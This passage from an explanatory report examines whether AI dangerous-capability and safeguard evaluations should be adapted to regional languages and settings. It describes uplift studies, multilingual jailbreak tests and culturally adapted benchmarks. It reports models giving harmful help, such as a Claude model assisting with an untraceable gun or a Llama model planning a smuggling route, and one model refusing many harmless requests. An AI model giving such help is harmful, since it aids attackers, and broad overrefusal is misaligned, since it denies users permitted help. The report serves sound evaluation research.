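# Should dangerous-capability evaluations be localized to regional threat actors and contexts?

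## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and whose threats it assumes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attacks on computer systems, and a few concern influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shift public opinion. AI companies use these evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. AI safety institutes (some now under other names), the government bodies that test advanced AI models, also run them.

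Localizing an evaluation means changing its language, actors, targets, laws or baselines to fit a particular country or region. The case for doing so rests partly on the premise that today's tests assume attackers, laws and institutions familiar to Americans. That premise is true of some parts of a test but not others.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran on a model before release. The study began with a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about who attacks, with what skills and resources, by what route and against what target. The assumed attacker is a non-expert who wants to cause at least 100 casualties. The route runs from acquiring materials through production and delivery to evading defenses, and in the nuclear scenario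 it also includes crossing an international border.

The threat actor is the person, group or state that the threat model assumes is the attacker. Because real attackers are hard to recruit for studies, Amazon used stand-ins and set minimum and maximum levels of education for them. For chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course, which could be an Advanced Placement class taken in an American high school, but could not have finished a degree in the field. Each participant received a weapon type, a target and a persona with a life history and a path to radicalization, and had to write an attack plan.

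The study compared three groups over two days. One group planned with only a traditional search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Gupta and colleagues define generative uplift as the difference between first-day plans made with and without the model, and revisionist uplift as the difference between the third group's plans on the first and second days. The revisionist comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so the result mixes the model's help with the benefit of a second day's work.

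Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. A technical panel scored each step for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. An operational panel estimated, among other things, how likely security forces were to intercept the attacker. That estimate already depends on place, since graders have to assume particular security forces.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Plans written with the model were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon used the findings when deciding on safeguards and deployment.

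Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability before measuring it. It gets less attention in a study like this, where participants get out of the model what they know how to ask for. In automated tests, the evaluators do the elicitation themselves. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and extra computing time, and it warns that outsiders may put in far more effort than the company's own testers. When evaluators decide how much effort to put into elicitation, they are therefore also making an assumption about the attacker.

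The last component is the threshold, the result at which the developer has said it will act. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to trip before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" cyber ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify an attacker because the model carries out the attack itself.

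### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more likely an actor is to succeed with the model than with the other means available to that actor. For an actor $a$ in a setting $c$:

$$U(a,c) = P(\text{success} \mid a, c, \text{with model}) - P(\text{success} \mid a, c, \text{without model})$$

The second term is the baseline, which is what the actor could achieve without the model, using the web, books, tools and contacts within reach. If two attackers are equally capable once they have the model, the one who started with less has gained more. But an attacker who cannot get the materials fails with or without the model, so that attacker's uplift is close to zero however good the advice is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, compares this to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs; a model matters to the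 extent that it supplies the missing ones.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always show. In the formula above, $U$ can be negative.

Developers use different baselines. Amazon compares against today's public tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. None of these baselines specifies a country, and "unlimited access" also assumes that people everywhere can get the same tools.

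A baseline is hard to keep constant even when it ignores geography. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI in their results and that control participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Either raises the measured baseline and shrinks the apparent uplift.

### Ability and safeguards

A safeguard evaluation tests whether a deployed model refuses or blocks harmful requests, not what it is able to do. Google separates the two by assessing "inherent" risk before any protections are applied and "residual" risk afterward.

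The distinction matters in practice because a model's hazardous knowledge is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological material. It measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, used an automated attacker to test each model's resistance over five rounds, and separately scored how usable the answers were when a model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, with defense scores from 60.2 to 99.6 out of 100. Models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they complied. Some of the resistance came from outside the models. At one extreme, 78.6 percent of turns returned no text, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filtering in the service around the model.

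Localization affects tests of safeguards and tests of uplift differently. Anyone can type a request in any language, so a safeguard that fails in one language fails for attackers everywhere, including those who have to use a translator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommends covering more languages in tests of safeguards than in tests of ability. Uplift depends on what attackers in a given place already have. An evaluator who tests only the finished product in a new language and gets few harmful answers cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the request, so the Forum advises testing the model and the deployed product separately.

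### Describing the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a common way to specify threat actors. It uses six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers, and a complete profile gives a tier or a range of tiers for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
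|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Extends what the field thought possible | A standard vocabulary for sharing cyber threat intelligence |
| Prior domain knowledge | None relevant | Intuitive mastery | Theories of skill and tacit knowledge |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | Institution of 100 or more | 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2007 |
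| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | A model of computer intrusions, for the step from borrowed to owned infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, 1994–2013, plus individual cases |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 272 cases from the American Terrorism Study; global data on computer intrusions |

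Zhang's argument starts from the definition of uplift, which involves subtracting a baseline. Two laboratories that assume different attackers subtract different baselines, so each reports "a delta against a different zero". Their results may look like measurements of the same risk when they are not, and if neither laboratory states its assumptions, readers can't notice the difference. One objection is that a shared scheme would restrict organizations that have good reasons to worry about different attackers. Zhang replies that the scheme requires only that they describe their attackers in the same terms, which makes their disagreement visible.

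Two of Zhang's examples would both fit the label "moderately capable actors" in a safety policy, but they need different tests, so the label would not help an evaluator choose between them. The first is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone for months with access to a university laboratory and very little money. This person needs little teaching, so a useful test would measure help with planning and use participants with expertise. The second is a criminal group of five with money, rented infrastructure and some skill with AI, but little knowledge of its target and only days to act. The test for this group should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target.

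The scheme has no attribute for language, country or jurisdiction, but some of its existing attributes depend on them. Fifty thousand dollars buys more laboratory time in some countries than in others, and which resources are "publicly available" depends on local law and suppliers. The financial and time tiers also rely on Western European and American terrorism records, although Zhang adds other cases, such as the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo. These gaps don't invalidate the proposal. Zhang designed the table to take new rows, and one for the legal and material setting would be an obvious addition.

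### Are the assumed threats American?

Companies set out the dangers they test for in their safety frameworks. Zhang collected every description of a CBRN or cyber attacker in the frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. Anthropic writes of people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", and Google DeepMind of "low to medium resourced actors". Magic, a coding-model company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. None of the quoted passages mentions a country, region or language. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy comes closest to mentioning geography. It describes a well-funded team with support from recent PhDs from "top-tier international programs", which doesn't suggest a specifically American threat.

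Fuller scenarios might show more, but few are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) found that only Meta and xAI published concrete ones, and that no company published estimates of their probability or severity. Nine of the twelve developers in the sample belong to American companies, partly because several companies elsewhere had not published frameworks. At the time of that assessment, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu and MiniMax had promised frameworks but not published them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not promised any.

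Developers differ in how they treat influence operations, where the audience's country plausibly matters most. Google has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its threshold system in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations.

The evidence on language is more direct. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of CBRN and advanced cyber abilities, including the public benchmarks, are "especially concentrated in English". The Forum represents companies that run these tests, so it is in a position to know, and the admission does not benefit its members. However, it gives no count. Its figure of 10 to 20 languages for most benchmarks refers to multilingual safety tests in general, many of which cover matters like toxicity and hate speech. A test in English can still be designed to model an attacker in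 Lagos or Manila.

The Forum also points out that where a country has weak controls on access to biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help. A test that doesn't specify a setting in effect assumes one, most likely the one its authors know. Small details support this reading, such as the Advanced Placement classes in Amazon's eligibility rules. So does the choice of participants, since *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most hands-on uplift studies to use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. But this evidence is scattered, and the use of college students doesn't point to any particular country.

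One Chinese study suggests that leaving the attacker's location unspecified is more a habit of the field than an American one, though a single study is limited evidence. Jin and colleagues, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, use prompts in both Chinese and English and draw some of their science questions from a Chinese college-entrance examination. Yet their assumed attacker is quite similar to Amazon's. The attacker has general scientific literacy but no specialist expertise or laboratory, and they don't state the attacker's country.

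Dangerous-capability evaluations are concentrated in English, and company frameworks do not specify a location. Both points are well documented, though the concentration in English has not been quantified. The unstated location may well be the United States for many tests, but this is an inference from who writes them and from details like the course requirements. Outsiders cannot easily check it because developers increasingly keep CBRN and cyber test items private for fear of helping attackers. An institute with access to the items could check by counting which countries, agencies and suppliers appear in the scenarios.

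## Whether safeguards and abilities hold across languages

Evaluators who test a model only in English assume that it refuses the same harmful requests in other languages, such as Swahili, and that it performs no better in those languages than in English. Either assumption can fail without the other, and researchers have studied the first far more than the second.

### The Network's test in ten languages

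*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of safeguards that Singapore's AI safety institute led for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network is a group of AI safety institutes from several countries, and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public datasets and translated them, in whole or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. This produced over 6,000 new prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

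Singapore ran the prompts on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. A language model acting as a judge graded each response first, and then human annotators from the institutes graded it. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Where the two grades differed, the human's counted.

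On average, 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable. The largest gaps from the English result were roughly 10 to 15 percent, and the typical gap was smaller. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as Swahili did, even though models have far more text to learn from in those two languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with at least one of the models giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

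English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its acceptability was about 8 percent below the best other language for Model A and about 14 percent below for Model B. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, but it is still surprising that English did worse. One possible reason is that English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the information anyway, and a fluent, detailed answer has more in it for a grader to object to.

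Some safety scores also reflect how well a model handles the language. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. When a user asked in Farsi about creating malware, a model gave general information about software development and never addressed the malicious part. The French institute found an answer that counted as acceptable only because the model had misread the task. After translation, some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to. For example, a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* doesn't test copyright in Canada, where the poem's protection expired in 2016.

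Each result comes from a single run. The institutes checked beforehand that repeated runs agreed, but only in English, Japanese and Mandarin. The Farsi and Cantonese sets contained no jailbreaking prompts, so scores in those languages aren't directly comparable with those in French or Korean. Both models are also old, since the Network published its first summary in February 2025. That summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), warns against treating the results as a sign that either model is safe to release. The exercise is good evidence that refusals vary by language, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would help build a weapon, because none of the prompts measured uplift for CBRN weapons.

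### Errors by AI judges

The human annotators disagreed with the AI judge in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, the rate was 5 percent or less. The most common cause of disagreement was answers that began with a disclaimer but then gave harmful content. The judge often rated these answers acceptable, which makes a model look safer than it is.

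Other errors depended on how people use a language. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, possibly because a flat refusal can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start. The judge also rejected a ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the same ballad when the man had a Western name. In French, the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time and disagreed mostly about whether an answer was a refusal. A single disagreement rate can therefore combine different problems.

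These errors are large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. The disagreement rate in Japanese is higher than the widest gap from English. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the automated results had looked fairly similar across languages until human experts reviewed them.

More recent judges still do worse outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 AI judges with human graders on English prompts and their Korean translations. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Thirteen of the 14 judges agreed less with humans in Korean. Kappa for Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge in English, fell from 0.80 to 0.65. The sample had only 97 tasks, so the individual figures are rough. On the translated prompts, risk scores from a panel of judges picked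 for accuracy in English had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores, compared with 0.84 for a panel that included two Korean models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating AI judges separately in each language before relying on them.

### Splitting a failure into its causes

When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, its safeguards may be weak in every language, the prompt may be hard to refuse in any language, Swahili may be hard for all models, or something about that prompt in Swahili may cause the failure. A failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, 2026) separates them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Here, models take the place of students, prompts take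 the place of questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

For prompt $i$, model $j$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe answer is:

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's robustness and the second is the difficulty it faces.

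| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The model's general robustness |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much more or less robust this model is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Difficulty particular to this prompt in this language |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

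English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero there. If a model has $\theta = 2$ and a prompt has $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the chance of a safe answer in English is $\sigma(2)$, or about 88 percent. Suppose another language adds 0.3 to every prompt and a further 1.2 to this one. The chance drops to $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62 percent. Most of that drop comes from the 1.2 specific to this prompt, so an evaluator should check the prompt's translation and wording before concluding that the model is unsafe in the whole language.

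The data alone cannot separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, because a language that is hard throughout gives the same results as one in which every prompt happens to be hard. To separate them, the researchers chose as "anchors" the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of $\tau$ are small unless the data strongly indicate otherwise.

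They fitted the statistical model to answers from 61 configurations, each an AI model with particular randomness settings. The AI models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each configuration answered 315 prompts from the public MultiJail dataset ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million responses.

Unexpectedly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in languages with little training text. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0 percent of English prompts and 12.3 percent of Bengali ones. GPT models mostly showed the expected pattern, and their failure rates were often highest in Swahili or Javanese. The reversal is less widespread than the count of 22 suggests, because that count includes all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude, and many are the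 same model at different settings. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was also only about 3 percent.

A model might seem safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. The researchers checked this for Grok and found that it had failed to understand the request in 2.2 percent of responses, too few to explain the difference. When they repeated the analysis on a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most often in English, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first dataset. Which models are weakest in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

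Poor translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in $\tau$, although it mattered in some extreme cases, such as a prompt about hot-wiring a car that had become one about warming a car up. Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found cultural mismatches in 12 of them, such as references to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues adapted both the language and the institutions in prompts to Korea.

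Repeated answers to the same prompt varied more in languages with little training text. This is a problem for the Network's results because it repeated runs only in English and two other languages with plenty of data. Averages over hundreds of prompts are fairly stable even with single runs, but the verdict on one prompt in Telugu may change if the prompt is run again.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses others, so a single robustness score describes most of the differences between models. This result was strong on MultiJail and borderline on XSafety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models at the UK's AI Security Institute and found three factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness. Both results can hold if refusal is mostly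 one trait within a broader set of safety traits.

The Stanford model can also predict results in a language left out of the fitting. It scored 0.875 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing, while predictions from language-specific failure rates did no better than chance. For an unfamiliar model family it scored 0.834, slightly worse than the 0.863 achieved by looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language.

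Human checks of the AI judge in this study were less rigorous outside English. Native speakers graded responses in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages. Zhang and colleagues interpret these checks as evidence that the judge was not biased toward English. Yet the judge's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.96 in English and between 0.80 and 0.83 across the full ten-language sample, which suggests that this judge, too, was more accurate in English.

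### Newer models and smaller languages

Lee and colleagues ran the MultiJail prompts on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The unsafe rate was 24.5 percent in the three languages with the least training text (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2 percent in the four with the most, including English, a difference that is not statistically significant. They conclude that the gap has largely closed for frontier models. They also say the gap is within one point for all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figures put Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8 points. The gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1-8B. Another reason for caution is that MultiJail has been public since at least 2024, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts.

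A test with newly written prompts also found small differences. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scores models from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal). It compares each model's score on English prompts with its score on a combined sample of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts. Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1 on both, but only because moderation in the companies' interfaces blocked every prompt before the model saw it. The other 12 scored about 0.03 lower on the combined sample, on average. Since a quarter of that sample is English, the gap between English and the other three languages is about a third larger than 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 to 0.53. Both DeepSeek models were slightly safer on the combined sample, which agrees with what the Stanford group found for DeepSeek.

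All of these languages have millions of speakers and appear in existing benchmarks. Results are worse for languages that don't meet those conditions. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent. That drop is too large to dismiss, but the figures are not rates of harmful help, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker.

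*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller difference in one open-weight model. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts in five other languages, with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. The true English rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 2 percent failure rate would give no unsafe answers to 75 prompts about one time in five. The study used machine translation and an automated classifier, and its results don't show how much of the difference comes from either one.

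A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it refuses too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused many of these in every language, and the study attributes the model's near-zero rate of successful attacks to this broad refusal. An evaluator who counted only harmful answers would judge the model very safe and miss how often it refused legitimate requests.

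Together, the newer studies suggest that the gap is now small for leading models in widely spoken languages but can still be large elsewhere. They don't support treating English as the safest language for every model. The language with the weakest safeguards also differs between developers, so evaluators can't assume that testing one particular language will reveal a model's weakest safeguards.

### Does an English test already show the ceiling?

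One objection to testing abilities in many languages doesn't apply to testing safeguards. To find out whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, an evaluator needs to measure its best performance across all languages. If the model performs best in English, adding a Telugu test raises the cost without changing the answer. A Telugu-speaking attacker can translate questions and answers, so the model's weakness in Telugu offers little protection.

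The evidence mostly supports the view that models perform best in English, at least for older models. In the Network's exercise, models invented facts and produced gibberish more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, cites research showing that models perform about 20 percent worse in Cantonese than in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* concluded that part of its own test measured capability instead of safety.

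Newer models probably have smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in 0.32 percent of the Javanese responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and none in other languages. Understanding a short request is much easier than solving a hard technical problem, so this is only weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The ceiling argument fails only if a model does better in another language than in English, so equal performance would not refute it. None of these studies shows a model doing better in another language on a difficult technical task. The Network did run cyber tasks in Japanese and Korean, but its 2025 summary gives no scores by language.

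The Frontier Model Forum replies that relevant technical knowledge is spread across non-English literature and communities, so tests in English alone may understate what a model can supply. This could happen in two ways, which call for different tests. A model might learn something from Russian papers and be able to explain it in English, in which case the evaluator needs questions about that material but can ask them in English. Or the model might produce the information only when asked in Russian, in which case an English test would miss it regardless of the topics it covered. The Forum gives no example or measurement of either.

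Evaluators could test this safely by collecting harmless technical facts that appear mainly in Russian or Chinese sources, for example, then asking about them in both that language and English and comparing the scores. Models with search tools need a separate test, since a search in Chinese returns different documents from a search in English. If English scores were as high, the case for translating ability tests would be weak. If they were lower, English scores could not be treated as an upper limit on a model's ability in other languages for that kind of knowledge.

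Refusals may be stronger in English than in other languages, so an English test score can serve as a ceiling only if the evaluators have removed the safeguards or measured ability despite them.

Even if the ceiling argument is correct, uplift also depends on the baseline, which is how well a person does without the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an English-speaking novice succeeds 30 percent of the time alone and 40 percent with a model. A novice who reads only a language with few technical sources succeeds 5 percent of the time alone and 30 percent with the model. The model is more capable in English, but it adds 10 points for the first person and 25 for the second. Such differences are why the Forum wants baselines built from web searches in the target language. An evaluator who accepts the ceiling argument can test the model's ability in English but still needs to measure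 the baseline locally.

Developers' system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release, give little prominence to language. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for users under 18, images, jailbreaks and health, but none for languages other than English. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings for biological, cyber and self-improvement evaluations do not mention language either. Some of the tests may still have been multilingual, since such a test could appear under any of these headings. Developers could make this clear by reporting the language of each test and the scores by language, as the Forum recommends for multilingual evaluations.

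## Separating the effect of country from the effect of language

A test translated into Korean keeps its original setting. If an English prompt mentions an American agency, a Chicago address and a supplier in Texas, so does its Korean translation. The score on the translation shows how a model handles Korean, but not how it would respond to someone planning an attack in Busan. Evaluators could instead write new Korean prompts set in Korea, but if the scores then differed from the English ones, they couldn't tell whether the language or the setting had caused the difference.

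### Changing the setting as well as the words

Transcreation means translating a test item and also changing its people, institutions and setting to those of another country. For example, combining two languages with two settings gives four versions of a harmless question about a lost driver's license.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | "I lost my license in Columbus. What should I take to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles?" | "I lost my license in Daegu. What should I take to the license examination office?" |
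| **Korean** | The Columbus question, in Korean | The Daegu question, in Korean |

Differences down a column show the effect of language, and differences across a row show the effect of setting. An evaluator who only translates has only the left-hand column and so cannot measure the effect of setting.

Transcreation changes the correct answer as well as the question, so the grading criteria have to change too. Each Korean substitute also has to play the same role as the original. Licensing offices are easy to match, but military sites are harder because the Korean counterpart may be better guarded or less well known.

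### Two languages and two settings

Lee and colleagues at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built ROK-FORTRESS on this plan. Of its 1,235 tasks, 739 come from FORTRESS, an earlier English benchmark. Each task has an adversarial prompt designed to extract harmful content, often with a trick such as role-play. It also has a harmless prompt on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much, and up to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer.

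Of these tasks, 565 contain nothing specific to a country and exist only in English and Korean. The other 670 exist in all four versions. Native Korean speakers replaced the American references with Korean counterparts, then translated the result back into English to check that the meaning was preserved. They adapted the grading questions in the same way, for example by replacing Groom Lake in Nevada with the Anheung test site in Korea.

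A panel of three AI judges answers each grading question by majority vote. The risk score for one answer is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains the harmful content that question $i$ asks about and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ ranges from 1 to 3 according to severity. If a task has three grading questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, an answer that contains only the most serious item scores 3/6, or 50 on a scale of 100. A refusal scores zero.

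Lee and colleagues measured the effect of language by subtracting the Korean score from the English score on the 565 country-neutral tasks. They measured the effect of setting on the other 670 tasks by subtracting the score in the Korean setting from the score in the American setting, averaged over both languages. A positive number means the Korean version drew less harmful answers.

The effects of country and language were both positive on average across 14 models, in all four security domains. The researchers had instead expected Korean details to get past safeguards built around Western threats.

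| Domain | Tasks | Language effect (points) | Setting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and explosives | 389 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Political violence and terrorism | 370 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Crime and financial fraud | 382 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| Leaks about military sites and infrastructure | 94 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| All | 1,235 | 10.2 | 4.5 |

The setting effect differs between domains only within the margin of error. The language effect is more than twice the setting effect, but the two were estimated from different sets of tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

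Both effects varied a good deal between models. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language effect, at 28 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's and Qwen 3's answers to the country-neutral tasks were no less harmful in Korean than in English. K-EXAONE, made by the Korean company LG, had the largest setting effect, at 12 points, so training a model for Korea doesn't stop Korean names from affecting its answers. All 14 models had lower risk scores in the Korean setting when tested in English, and 11 did when tested in Korean.

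The combined effect of country and language is not always the sum of their separate effects. For K-EXAONE, switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by 7.7 points less in the Korean setting than in the American one. For Kanana 2, another Korean model, the difference was 7.0 points. These were the only two differences that remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once, and the other two Korean models didn't show this pattern. An evaluator who measured each effect separately and added them together would overestimate how safe K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 are when both the setting and the language are Korean.

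The small average effect of setting also hides many changes in both directions. Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which changing the setting changed whether the same model answered safely. The Korean setting made the answer safer in 1,072 of them and less safe in 751. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused for Incheon, citing Korean law. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. An institute in Seoul would want to find the cases where the Korean setting makes a model less safe, and an average difference of four points in the safe direction does not reveal them.

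### Why the Korean prompts were less effective

The attackers who wrote the prompts had refined them against American frontier models. Tricks that depend on exact wording or a familiar American detail may stop working when a translator changes them. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to one or two plain sentences with no tricks. On average, models complied with 9.6 percent of these direct requests, and the overall language effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.9 points.

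That figure averages opposite results. The five closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were still 4.5 points safer in Korean. The five open models from outside Korea were 6.0 points less safe in Korean, as earlier research on translated attacks would predict. So Korean appears safer in the main results partly because the attackers developed their attacks in English. A team that developed its attacks in Korean and then translated them into English might well find the reverse.

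General caution explains another part of the difference, since models also refused the harmless prompts more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. But when Lee and colleagues left out all refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. Errors by the AI judges, which agree less with humans in Korean, may also contribute. Human graders checked 97 tasks and found a difference in the same direction for all five models they looked at, though it was significant for only two.

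The design is good at isolating the effect of changing names and places while keeping the attacker's intent the same. It cannot show why the names matter. A model might refuse because it identifies a Korean agency as sensitive, or answer vaguely because it has little information about the agency. The design also cannot reveal attacks that exist only in Korea, because the transcreated tasks start from scenarios with an American counterpart.

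### Evidence that local settings weaken safeguards

By contrast, culturally adapted prompts succeeded more often than generic or translated ones in two Korean benchmarks that Lee and colleagues discuss, CAGE and KSAFE-MM. Both cover a broader range of harms than national security, and KSAFE-MM also uses images.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for Africa. It took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a widely used English benchmark, rewrote them for African settings, and translated both sets into seven African languages. Here too, the effect of setting depended on the language. In English, the African setting raised the attack success rate for all nine models in the detailed results by between 6 and 20 points, and the average rose from about 6 to 17 percent. In Yoruba, the average rose only from about 22 to 25 percent, and the rate fell slightly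 for four of the nine models.

The two sets of prompts are not equivalent, however. Akinode and colleagues say that the adapted prompts are usually richer than the originals. For instance, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in two named Ugandan exams. The adapted prompt is more specific and sounds more like a question about something that happens than a request for help. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse the original prompts, which are public. ROK-FORTRESS controls the content more tightly, so it better estimates the effect of changing names alone, though the prompts in *TukaBench* are closer to how a local person might phrase a request.

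Neither result represents the general effect of local context. The direction of the effect depends on the country, how the attackers developed their prompts, and how much they changed those prompts when adapting them.

### Ten countries with one language each

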